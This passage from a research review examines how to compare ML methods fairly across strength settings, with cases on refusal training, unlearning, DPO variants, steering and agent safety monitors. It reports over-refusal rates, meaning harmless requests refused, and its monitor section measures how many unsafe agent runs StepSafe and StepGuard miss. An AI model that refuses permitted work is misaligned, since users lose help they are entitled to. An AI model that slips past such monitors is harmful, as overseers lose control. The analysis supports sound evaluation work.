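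Yuan and colleagues tested one amount of training per method, and equal amounts of training may not produce equally strong interventions. If more refusal training always made a model safer and less helpful, their result would still show a better trade-off, because no other amount of refusal training could match the safe-completion model on both safety and helpfulness. The sweeps of margins and data mixtures show that refusal training doesn't always follow this pattern. Training the refusal version with, for example, half and twice as much safety data would test whether it does here.

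The new reward could also have a strength setting. It could be h · sᵏ, where a larger k penalizes doubtful answers more heavily. Suppose a request has two possible replies, a detailed one with h = 1 and s = 0.6, and a cautious one with h = 0.5 and s = 1. At k = 1, which is the published formula, the detailed reply gets a reward of 0.6 and the cautious one gets 0.5. At k = 2, the detailed reply's reward falls to 0.36, while the cautious one's stays at 0.5. Training at several values of k would show how much helpfulness the method keeps when a developer needs it to be stricter, as with questions about dangerous pathogens.

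## Which published rankings changed when methods were compared across their range?

Researchers have checked some published rankings by running the competing methods over a range of strengths or by setting them up more equally. In four cases, the accepted ranking reversed or largely disappeared. Two are from the neighbouring fields of text generation and algorithmic fairness, and the other two concern removing knowledge from a model and training a model on preferences.

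### Text generators and sampling temperature

Maximum likelihood training, the usual method for language models, raises the probability of each next word given the real words before it. When the model writes, it continues from its own words instead, and many researchers blamed this mismatch for incoherent text. Their remedy was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network writes text, a second learns to distinguish it from human text, and the first learns to produce text that the second misclassifies as human. The papers on SeqGAN (2017) and several successors reported better text than ordinary language models produced.

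Most of these reports measured only quality. In one common test, a fixed network with random weights generates the training data, so researchers can calculate the probability that network assigns to any generated sentence. The score is the average negative log-probability, and lower is better. Four GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, while an ordinary language model scored 9.40.

In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) pointed out that this score for the ordinary model came from a sampling temperature of 1. Temperature divides the model's raw word scores before they become probabilities. If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%. A lower temperature therefore gives more predictable text, with higher quality and less variety.

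At a temperature of 0.4, the ordinary model scored 5.50, better than all four GANs. At 0.001 it got the best score of all, 4.58, but wrote the same sequence over and over, so a quality score alone can't rank these methods.

Caccia and colleagues then ran the models at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. On the artificial data, the ordinary model beat the GANs trained by reinforcement learning at every level of diversity. It tied with CoT, a more complicated method with a similar training objective. On news text, it beat every other method tested.

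The news results include figures for overlap in short word sequences. More overlap with real news is treated as a sign of higher quality, and less overlap among the generated sentences shows less repetition.

| Source of the text | Overlap with real news | Overlap with itself |
|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |

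At this one temperature, the ordinary model's text is both better and more varied than LeakGAN's. SeqGAN's text is worse than the ordinary model's but more varied, so ranking those two required the temperature sweep.

The GANs had probably looked good because adversarial training narrows a model's choice of words, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. Caccia and colleagues saw variety drop sharply as soon as this training began. Earlier papers had in effect compared a GAN at a low temperature with a language model at a higher one. Unequal tuning can't explain the reversal, since the team tried 300 configurations for its own GAN and a sixth as many for the ordinary language model.

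The experiment's measures are weaker than its design. In the table, text from two of the models overlaps with real news more than other real news does. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) showed that a simple model of five-word sequences scores almost as well as real text on overlap, although its sentences are very poor. Caccia and colleagues got the same ranking from a second pair of measures, which use language models as judges, but de Masson d'Autume and colleagues warn that such judges may favour models trained the same way as the judges.

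The case also doesn't rule out adversarial training. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues built a GAN that needed no maximum-likelihood training first, tested it over a range of temperatures, and found it comparable to an ordinary model in quality and diversity. It was still much worse at predicting real text. Its perplexity was 154, compared with 42 for the ordinary model (perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between).

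A similar dispute followed over min-p, a 2024 sampling method that discards any word much less probable than the most likely one. Its inventors reported better quality and diversity than older samplers, and a leading machine-learning conference selected their paper for an oral presentation. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) found that the original creative-writing tests used about twice as many settings for min-p as for one rival and ten times as many as for plain sampling.

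Testing a sampler at more settings tends to raise its best measured score, even when the extra settings are no better. Suppose all settings of both samplers are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If one sampler is tested at ten settings and the other at one, the best of the ten scores overestimates the first sampler's performance and will be about 1.5 points higher than the second sampler's score on average.

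When Schaeffer and colleagues tested each sampler at the same number of settings on grade-school mathematics problems, min-p's lead disappeared. With the prompt format that min-p's inventors recommended, it led for 2 of 12 models. In the inventors' second study with human raters, min-p beat the other samplers at some high temperatures, but only at settings where it scored lower than it did elsewhere, so anyone who wanted good text would not have used them.

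### Fairness methods and group thresholds

A classifier that predicts who has a high income meets one standard of fairness, called error-rate parity, if its true positive and false positive rates are the same for every group, such as every racial group. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and two co-authors proposed a simple way to achieve this, known as postprocessing. Developers train the classifier as usual, then give each group its own threshold. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on this method, mostly by altering the training data or algorithm.

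Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two mistakes had distorted these comparisons. An invented example shows both, where "gap" means the largest difference between any two groups in either error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary training | 82% | 20 points |
| A, thresholds set for no gap | 78% | 0 points |
| A, thresholds set for a 5-point gap | 80.5% | 5 points |
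| B, trained to be fair | 80% | 5 points |
| B, thresholds set for accuracy alone | 81% | 18 points |

A paper that compares B with the no-gap version of A will report that fair training adds 2 points of accuracy, but A had to meet a stricter standard. When both have a 5-point gap, A is half a point more accurate. This error was common because the standard postprocessing software could only produce exact equality, while most other methods leave some gap. Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap, so postprocessing can be reported as a curve instead of a single point.

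The other error is to compare methods that start from different classifiers. If B's underlying predictions are better, B may win even though its fairness training contributed nothing. Cruz and Hardt correct for this with "unprocessing", which takes the fair model's own scores and chooses the group thresholds that maximise accuracy, with no limit on the gap. In the example, B's scores can reach 81% accuracy and A's 82%, so A has the better predictions. Had B reached 84%, a developer could have applied postprocessing to B's scores instead.

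Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, each with 50 random configurations. This produced 1,000 models per test, or about 11,000 across 11 tests. Most of the data came from a large US census survey, with tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. In each test, they unprocessed every model, picked the most accurate one, and traced its curve by allowing larger and larger gaps. On held-out data, that curve matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error, in every test.

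The fairness methods can still be useful. On three of the five main census tasks, a fairness method produced the most accurate model, perhaps because some of these methods use far more computation (one took about ten times as long to train). Adjusting thresholds on that model's predictions then reduced the gap as well as any other method did.

The result is also limited to tabular data. Hardt and his co-authors proved in 2016 that postprocessing is close to optimal if a classifier's scores are close to the best possible predictions. Standard algorithms probably produce such scores on census tables, but they may not on images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. They could include only five fairness methods, partly because few have usable public code. Postprocessing also requires the operator to know each person's group when making the decision. Hardt was assessing his own method, although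 Cruz had helped develop one of its rivals.

### Unlearning at equal retention

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private or dangerous information, while leaving the rest intact. A method can easily remove knowledge by ruining the model, so a removal score means little without a retention score.

In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) trained models on a full benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make them forget 1%, 5% or 10% of it. They measured what a model retained by how much of an answer it had to be given before it could finish the rest word for word. If the first 30% is enough, the score is 0.7. The score should be low for the answers the model was meant to forget and high for the others.

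Gradient ascent, one of the oldest methods, reverses the usual training update to make the targeted answers less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts DPO to use only rejected answers, and its updates shrink as those answers become improbable. Wang and colleagues' version of NPO also uses a KL penalty to preserve answers the model should keep.

To compare the methods at equal retention, the team mixed each unlearned model with the original by averaging their weights:

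(1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

Here θ is the model's weights, and α runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the unlearned one). For Llama-2-7B, the target was the largest α that kept 90% of the original retention score. The table shows the results for forgetting 5% of the data.

| Method | Kept answers, before mixing | Targeted answers, before mixing | Kept answers, after mixing | Targeted answers, after mixing |
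|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

Before mixing, gradient ascent had the best possible removal score, but the model had forgotten everything else too. When mixing restored the model's other knowledge, nearly all of the knowledge targeted by gradient ascent came back, whereas NPO kept most of its effect after mixing.

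The match was only approximate. Gradient ascent ended with 94% of the original retention and NPO with 87%, slightly below the target, which favours NPO. But the difference is too small to explain the result. Wang and colleagues also ran a looser match, and linear interpolation between gradient ascent's two results gives it a score of about 0.62 on targeted answers at NPO's level of retention, still far above 0.11.

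NPO did not outperform gradient ascent in every setting. When the same Llama model had to forget only 1% of the data, gradient ascent removed more (a score of 0.13, against 0.25 for NPO, where lower is better) and was slightly ahead on retention. Across two models and three amounts of data, each method removed more in three of the six settings. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models trained with gradient ascent had partly learned to avoid the exact wording. When the questions and answers were paraphrased, NPO did better in five of the six settings.

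They also report that the ranking stays the same however much retention they require, but their figures for the 5% Llama test don't support this. With a target of 40% of the original retention, gradient ascent scored 0.12 on targeted answers and NPO scored 0.19. With a target of 60%, gradient ascent scored 0.16 and NPO 0.28. But NPO also kept more of the other knowledge (0.54 against 0.35 at the 40% target, and 0.64 against 0.47 at 60%). The looser targets therefore didn't match the two methods on retention, and neither method dominates.

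Gradient ascent with a tuned KL penalty did as well as NPO at the same retention, although earlier papers had often dismissed gradient ascent and its variants as ineffective. NPO needed that tuning too. At the customary penalty weight of 1, it scored 0.61 on targeted answers, not much better than plain gradient ascent. At a weight of 20 it scored 0.11, and at 50 it scored 0.04. Most of the apparent difference between the two methods therefore seems to come from the penalty.

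Mixing can make two finished models comparable in strength, but it can't undo a poor choice of training settings. Stopping the penalised version of gradient ascent after three passes through the data instead of five lowered its matched score from 0.095 to 0.005. A gentler run of plain gradient ascent might also beat a mixture of the original model and one badly damaged by training.

### Preference-training algorithms with the same preparation

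Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO since it appeared in 2023. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight algorithms after removing two differences in how people normally use them.

One difference was that developers usually run DPO on a model that has already had supervised training on example answers, while two of the newer algorithms, ORPO and ASFT, combine supervised and preference training in a single stage. When Gorbatovski and colleagues gave them a separate supervised stage first, ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, and ASFT's rose from 14.5% to 16.4%. DPO scored 23.4% in the same experiment, so this change alone was enough to bring ORPO level with DPO. The one-stage versions had trained for up to two passes through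 the data to keep total training similar.

The other difference was that ORPO and ASFT had no strength setting equivalent to DPO's β, which amounts to fixing it at 1. The team added one and tuned it. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tuning raised ORPO's win rate by 3.46 percentage points and ASFT's by 8.27. On a simpler task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points. Without tuning, ASFT would have looked like a failure on that task, but at its best setting it won 87% of comparisons, compared with 90 to 93% for the other seven algorithms.

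The team then tested every algorithm with at least six values of β and four learning rates. The table gives the best win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

| Algorithm | Type | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% |
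| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% |

With the smaller model, all eight algorithms are within about a point of each other, which is roughly the margin of error. With the larger one, every pairwise algorithm still beat every pointwise one by at least 3.6 points. Pairwise algorithms train on the comparison between a preferred and a rejected answer, while pointwise ones separately raise the probability of good answers and lower that of bad ones. The pairwise algorithms also had the better frontier of win rate against KL divergence, so their advantage doesn't come only from drifting further from the starting model.

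The title and abstract therefore overstate the result a little. The abstract says tuned ORPO and ASFT match methods like DPO. ORPO did, but ASFT stayed 6 points behind DPO on the larger model. The study also covers only a few datasets and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and it used other language models as judges.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) supports the broad conclusion with repeated runs. It trained 20 DPO variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, five times each, and none was significantly better than plain DPO. The best was again ORPO, at 53.9% against 49.8% for plain DPO. Its p-value of 0.013 would normally count as significant, but the threshold was 0.0026 because so many variants were tested. Five runs per variant can easily miss a real improvement of a few points, so the experiment rules out large gains more convincingly than small ones. The paper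 also found that rankings can reverse between model sizes.

Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran DPO over a dense grid of settings and concluded that developers need to choose β and the learning rate afresh for each model, dataset and goal. The settings with the lowest loss on held-out data were often not the best on benchmarks, so choosing settings by that loss was a poor shortcut. A researcher who copies a rival method's published settings into a new experiment may therefore unintentionally make that method look worse than it is.

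### Rankings that held across the range

Comparing methods across their range doesn't always change the ranking. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared training on fresh answers from the current model (online) with training on a fixed set of answers (offline). It measured quality over a range of KL divergences on four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. With both approaches, quality rose and then fell as divergence increased. Online training was generally better at the same divergence, and it peaked higher on every dataset. KL divergence is an imperfect scale for comparing different methods, but the peak heights don't depend on it.

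Some of the rankings in Wang and colleagues' unlearning tests were equally stable. On the 5% Llama test, gradient ascent with a KL penalty removed more targeted knowledge at all three levels of retention than either RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations, or a method that trains the model to give a new reply such as "I don't know". The penalised method scored between 0.00 and 0.09 on targeted answers, while the other two never scored below 0.20. Retention was close to equal this time, so testing at any one of the three levels would have given the same winner.

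Cruz and Hardt found that classifier rankings were similarly stable. After unprocessing, the more accurate of two models generally stayed ahead at every permitted gap. The trained steering vector in AXBENCH also stayed ahead across the range.

### Has single-point reporting misled alignment research?

The four cases show that omitting a sweep can hide or reverse a ranking, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in alignment research. Two come from text generation and fairness, separate fields whose results may not transfer. In the two cases closer to alignment, the corrections were partial. NPO and gradient ascent each did better on exact wording in three of the six unlearning settings, and the gap between pairwise and pointwise training remained after a thorough search.

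Published examples are also subject to a selection effect, because a re-measurement that overturns a well-known result makes a good paper, while one that confirms it may end up in an appendix or go unpublished. Cruz and Hardt list similar overturned results in web search, recommendation systems and image generation, which suggests a general weakness in how machine-learning researchers compare methods. But estimating how often results are overturned would require counting the confirmations too. The change in steering gain ratio with dose is stronger evidence from within safety research, but it concerns one measure in one study.

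The cases also call for different remedies. The GANs, the fairness methods and the unlearned models had been compared at unequal strength, which a curve or a matched comparison fixes. ORPO and ASFT suffered mainly from unequal preparation and tuning, as min-p's rivals did. An equal search over settings would have been enough for them, even if the paper then reported only the best point for each method. A strength curve does not prevent unequal preparation or tuning. Wang and colleagues could have traced NPO's whole curve with the penalty weight left at 1 and still have plotted a badly tuned method.

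## How can two strength curves be compared?

Even when two methods have had equal preparation and tuning, researchers have to decide which points on their curves to compare. The same number can mean very different strengths in the two methods, so giving both the same setting may not make for a fair comparison.

### Equal settings are not equal doses

The effect of a KL weight depends on the scale of the reward. If two equally likely answers have proxy rewards of 1 and 0, the policy that maximises the penalised objective at β = 0.1 gives the higher-scoring answer more than 99.99% of the time. If a second reward model ranks the answers the same way but scores them 0.1 and 0, the figure at the same β is 73%.

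Steering coefficients vary even more. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) used vectors of length 1 to steer four models toward longer answers. The table shows the largest coefficient at which each model still reliably finished its answers.

| Model | Typical size of activations | Largest reliable coefficient | Coefficient ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 4 | 0.38 |
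| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 8 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | 200 | 0.50 |

A coefficient of 5 is too high for Mistral, but Qwen still works with one eight times as large. The effect of a coefficient also depends on the layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 of a model as at layer 22, and the output at layer 24 became incoherent.

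*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore expresses the strength as a fraction of the size of the activations. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses a similar measure,

η = |α| · m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average size of the unsteered activations at that layer. The last column of the table is this ratio. It reduces the spread between models from 50-fold to about sixfold, which is a large improvement but still far from equal doses. Nor does it help with methods that have a different kind of setting, such as an angle of rotation.

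### Dominance over the whole range

Dominance requires the fewest assumptions of the ways to compare measured benefits and drawbacks, and it can be extended from single points to whole curves. One curve dominates another if, for every point on the second, the first has a point at least as good on every measure, and the reverse is not true. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide how large a drawback a given benefit justifies.

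Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, checked whether any of 23 methods dominated another on two Gemma models, testing each adjustable method at a range of strengths. They measured benefit by how clearly answers expressed a target concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, and side effects by the average decline on eleven other measures, including fluency, mathematics and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation steering method made answers express the concept more clearly than prompting did without also causing more side effects.

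This doesn't mean that prompting dominates steering. On English prompts, A-PSR, a steering method trained to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, raised the smaller model's concept score by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting. It also reduced the relevance of the answers more than prompting did, by 0.48 points compared with 0.11. Someone who needs the stronger effect may still prefer A-PSR.

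The result also depends on how the side effects are combined. Yang and colleagues rescaled the eleven declines and weighted them equally. Suppose method X lowers a mathematics score by 0.20 and leaves jailbreak resistance unchanged, while method Y lowers mathematics by 0.05 and jailbreak resistance by 0.10. With equal weights, X has the larger average decline (0.100 against 0.075). If jailbreak resistance counts double, Y has the larger average decline (0.083 against 0.067). Treating each side effect as a separate measure avoids choosing weights, but then no method can dominate another that does better on even one side effect.

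Dominance gives no verdict when curves cross, as they do for the invented methods A and B at the start.

### Benefit at matched cost

When two methods' curves cross, an operator can still choose between them by deciding what level of side effects is acceptable. Researchers adjust each method to that level and compare the benefits. The unlearning comparison at 90% retention was done this way.

Gu and colleagues compared their agent monitor, StepSafe, with StepGuard at similar attack success (the share of unsafe runs missed) and at similar utility (the share of safe runs left uninterrupted). At an attack success of about 32.5%, the more permissive version of StepSafe has a utility of 84.3%, 5.8 points higher than StepGuard's 78.5%. At a utility near 80%, the default version misses 27.6% of unsafe runs, while StepGuard misses 32.7%. The second comparison is less closely matched, but the 1.5-point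 difference in utility also favours StepSafe. When the default version was trained with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for attack success and 0.8 for utility, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain gaps of 5 or 6 points.

The size of the gain can depend on which safety measure the researchers match. Attack success covers only four of the five benchmarks. The published scores imply that, across all five, default StepSafe flagged 73.0% of unsafe runs at some step, the permissive version 64.0% and StepGuard 67.7%, so the permissive version and StepGuard are not matched on this measure. A straight line between StepSafe's default and permissive settings gives a utility of 82.5% at StepGuard's 67.7%, which would reduce StepSafe's lead in utility from 5.8 points to 4.0.

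StepSafe has two points and StepGuard has one, so we can interpolate only for StepSafe, and the comparison holds only near StepGuard's setting. Extending StepSafe's line much further would be guesswork. For example, ShieldAgent, a far stricter monitor, had an attack success of 4.7% and a utility of 34.7%. Extending StepSafe's line to that attack success gives a utility of about 59%, but nobody has tested StepSafe near that level, and the real curve may fall much faster.

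Many researchers set a limit on side effects instead of matching them exactly across methods. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, report the strongest effect each method achieved while keeping both fluency and prompt adherence above 85%. A limit is easier to apply, but one method may barely meet it while another meets it easily, so part of the difference in benefit may reflect a difference in side effects.

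Raj tested how well such limits hold on new data. For four models, seven behaviours and both steering directions, Raj chose the coefficient that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three capability benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, allowing for sampling error. Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions.

| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable setting | Still effective and within the limit on fresh questions |
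|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from the capability tests. Raj points out that some of these failures may reflect measurement uncertainty rather than a real loss. The limit also applied only to the three chosen benchmarks. Grade-school mathematics was not one of them, and at the 3-point limit its accuracy fell by 10 points on average, although each test had only 64 questions.

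Raj also used matching to test whether the steering vectors had a specific effect. Random vectors, scaled to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts, had almost no effect on the target behaviour, while the real vectors changed the probability of the target answer by 12 percentage points on average. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, not only on how much it disrupts the model.

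### Tuning every method to the same coherence

An exact match usually requires a search. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, the paper that introduced A-PSR, compared how strongly different methods could bring out traits such as sycophancy at a coherence of 80 out of 100. For each method, they found the right coefficient by binary search:

1. Start with a range for α from 0 to 10.
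2. Steer the model with the midpoint, sample ten answers to each of 20 questions, and average a judge model's coherence ratings.
3. If coherence is above the target, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise, continue with the lower half.
4. Repeat until the range is narrower than 0.01, which takes ten halvings, or until a set number of steps.
5. Take the tested points with coherence just above and just below the target, and interpolate the trait score between them.

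If the trait score is 60 at a coherence of 82 and 70 at a coherence of 77, the estimate at 80 is 64.

The search relies on coherence falling steadily as α rises. It can also return an unnecessarily strong setting if the coherence target is low. For some methods, the trait score and coherence both fall once α is too large, so the search could end in a region where a weaker setting would do better on both measures.

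The main drawback is that the winner can depend on the target. Heyman and Vandeputte also matched the methods to the coherence that prompting achieved, which was a stricter target. These are the trait scores for Qwen2.5-7B, with all the steering methods applied only to the answer:

| Method | At a coherence of 80 | At prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector | 70.9 | 52.3 |
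| S-PSR | 87.2 | 61.5 |
| Prompting | not measured | 71.6 |

The difference of averages scores 4 points higher than the trained vector at the looser target and 17 points lower at the stricter one. At prompting's level of coherence, S-PSR, a single-layer relative of A-PSR, scores 10 points below prompting. S-PSR's 87.2 is higher than prompting's 71.6 only because those scores come from different levels of coherence.

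### Cost at matched benefit

Researchers can instead adjust the strength of each method until all give the same benefit, then compare their side effects. This suits developers who need a certain level of benefit and want to get it with the smallest side effects.

Bhandari and Wade used this approach to study whether steering damages a model more after quantisation, which saves memory by storing the model's weights with fewer bits. Comparing the models at equal coefficients could mislead, because the quantised models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the original's coefficient for the same effect on sentiment.

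They compared each 16-bit model with 8-bit and 4-bit versions, and extracted a separate steering vector from each version. They first set a target effect

E* = baseline + f · (extreme − baseline)

where the extreme is the measured effect furthest from the unsteered baseline on the 16-bit model's curve, and f is 0.5, or 0.4 or 0.3 if steering to the higher target cost the 16-bit model too much accuracy. For each version, they found the coefficient α* that reached this target and calculated the capability cost

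cap(0) − cap(α*)

where cap is accuracy on 200 grade-school mathematics problems. If steering lowers accuracy from 86% to 83% in the 16-bit model and from 85% to 83% in the 8-bit one, the costs are 0.03 and 0.02, and the difference is −0.01.

For sentiment, the difference between the 8-bit and 16-bit versions averaged −0.010 over three models, with a 90% interval from −0.026 to +0.007. Bhandari and Wade had decided in advance to treat anything within ±0.03 as equivalent, and the whole interval lies inside those limits. For the 4-bit versions, the difference was −0.017, with an interval from −0.067 to +0.033, which is too wide to tell whether they are equivalent to the 16-bit versions. Bhandari and Wade present the 8-bit result as descriptive because the planned test covered 12 combinations of model and behaviour. No single model's result was precise enough to show equivalence.

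Subtracting each version's own baseline can hide a large loss. Compressing the Mistral model from 16 bits to 4 lowered its accuracy from 54.4% to 35.1% before any steering. Steering then appeared to lower the 4-bit model's accuracy by 8 points less than the 16-bit model's, but the 4-bit model had less accuracy to lose. Comparisons of accuracy loss at matched benefit therefore need to include the unsteered scores.

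### When the largest effect is a broken model

The same procedure failed when Bhandari and Wade steered the length of the model's reasoning. A moderate coefficient lengthened it gradually. In Qwen, for example, the median rose from 203 tokens to 258 at α = 40. Stronger steering made the models run on towards the 2,048-token limit until no answer finished properly. The median covered only finished answers, so the program recorded a length of zero when there were none.

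In three of the four models, the procedure used this zero as the extreme. With f = 0.5, the target was therefore about 102 tokens, half the baseline of 203, although the aim was to make the reasoning longer. The coefficient that matched this target lay between the last setting at which some answers finished and the first at which none did. In the fourth model, Mistral, the extreme came from runaway answers.

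The resulting costs mostly reflected the collapse. They averaged 0.08 when fewer than 5% of answers near the matched setting failed to finish properly, and 0.53 when at least 30% did.

Bhandari and Wade fixed the procedure with a censoring rule that discards every setting at which more than 10% of answers ran to the limit or became repetitive. They applied it before looking for the extreme or the matching coefficient. In the Qwen example, the extreme becomes 258 tokens and the target about 231, which is within the range where the model works. The number of 16-bit runs with an acceptable target rose from 0–2 out of five per model to 3–5.

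The corrected estimates of accuracy loss are still rough. Each length measurement used only about ten prompts, so two failures were enough to exclude a setting. Bhandari and Wade had measured accuracy near the old, faulty targets, so for Qwen and Gemma they interpolated the losses at the new ones. They could not calculate a loss for shorter reasoning because every model collapsed before reaching the lowest target.

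Matching can also be ambiguous when a benefit rises and then falls, because two settings can produce the same effect, one on each side of the peak. The weaker one is usually the fair choice. Near a plateau, a small error in the measured effect can change the matched setting a lot. The half-effect dose avoids the plateau because it comes from the middle of the curve.

### A test that barely registered the steering

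A matched comparison also depends on how well it measures the capability a model loses when steered. Bhandari and Wade originally planned to use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but accuracy stayed flat across steering strengths because they were steering only the last token position. On MMLU, the program reads the answer from a single pass through the model, so the steering acted just once. When they steered all positions, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36.

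They switched to mathematics problems with written solutions, where the steering acts again at each new token. If they had kept MMLU, steering would have seemed to cause almost no loss in performance in any version, and the 8-bit and 16-bit models would have looked equivalent whether or not they were. A similar insensitivity in the tests may explain part of Raj's result, since two of the three protected benchmarks were multiple-choice tests and the unprotected mathematics test required written solutions.

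### Area and hypervolume

A single number for each curve, usually the hypervolume, is convenient when there are many methods to rank. For two measures, the hypervolume is the area between the frontier and a reference point worse than every result. Each point on the frontier forms a rectangle with the reference point at the opposite corner, and the area is the total these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

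*The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) explains that a curve has a larger hypervolume than any curve it dominates, and that changing the units of either axis leaves the ranking unchanged. A change of units multiplies every area by the same factor, but a logarithmic axis can change the ranking because it gives more weight to differences between small rates.

When curves cross, the ranking can depend on the reference point. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common rule, which places the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst value on each measure among the points that no other point dominates. The table applies this rule to the invented methods A and B. The second row adds a third method, with a point at 2% of harmful requests answered and 90% of harmless ones refused.

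| Reference point (harmful answered, harmless refused) | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| 32.6%, 21.9% (rule applied to A and B) | 374 | 477 |
| 32.8%, 98.9% (after adding the third method) | 2,596 | 2,545 |
| 100%, 100% (the worst possible result) | 9,280 | 9,160 |

B wins in the first row and A in the other two, although neither method's results have changed. A distant reference point favours A because it gives more weight to extreme results, and A has the lowest rates of both harmful answers and refusals. Including the third method's setting reverses the ranking of A and B, even though most operators would never choose that setting.

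The number of tested settings also affects the comparison, because an extra point can increase the area but never reduce it. With a reference point of 40% attack success and 70% utility, StepGuard's single point covers an area of 62 and StepSafe's default version covers 124. Adding StepSafe's permissive version raises its area to 157. About a third of StepSafe's final lead therefore comes from its second setting, and a second setting might have increased StepGuard's area too.

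## How can a curve be measured affordably and without bias?

Cost often determines how many settings of a method are tested. Adding a point to the curve costs almost nothing for some strength parameters but requires a whole training run for others.

| Strength parameter | What another point requires |
|---|---|
| Classifier threshold | Recounting saved scores |
| Number of draws in best-of-n | New answers, or none if researchers saved a large enough pool |
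| Steering coefficient | New answers to every test prompt |
| Weight of a KL penalty | A new training run, then new answers |
| Amount of refusal training | A new training run or a saved checkpoint, then new answers |

Researchers can reuse saved scores to plot many points on a curve without generating new answers. Guan and colleagues had a probe score conversations that models had already completed, then plotted attack success and over-refusal over a range of thresholds, replacing every flagged answer with a refusal. Steering requires new answers at every setting. The same team tested two simple steering methods over 104 combinations of method, model, layer and strength, with 700 prompts each, which required about 73,000 answers.

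### One pool of answers for every n

Best-of-n can be measured directly by running it many times at each n and averaging the gold rewards, but even one run at every n from 1 to 64 takes 2,080 answers per prompt. *WebGPT* (2021), a report on an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, describes an estimator that needs only one pool of N answers to cover every n up to N.

Researchers rank the pool from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. The answer at rank i wins a group of n exactly when the other n − 1 members all rank below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(i − 1, n − 1) such groups out of C(N, n). The estimate is therefore an average of the gold rewards in which the answer at rank i has the weight

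C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Suppose a pool has four answers with gold rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, in order of rising proxy reward.

| n | Weights on the four answers | Estimated gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.400 |

The estimator is unbiased because every group of n from the pool is itself a fair sample of n answers. Drawing the answers in each group with replacement would understate the decline. At n = 4 it gives 0.53 instead of 0.40, because about a third of the groups miss the top-ranked answer.

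The binomial coefficients grow quickly (C(1000, 500) has 300 digits), so *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) rewrites each weight as a product of small fractions. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) gives a way to test the code. The best of n answers has an average percentile of n/(n + 1), so if we replace each gold reward with i/(N + 1), correct code will return exactly n/(n + 1).

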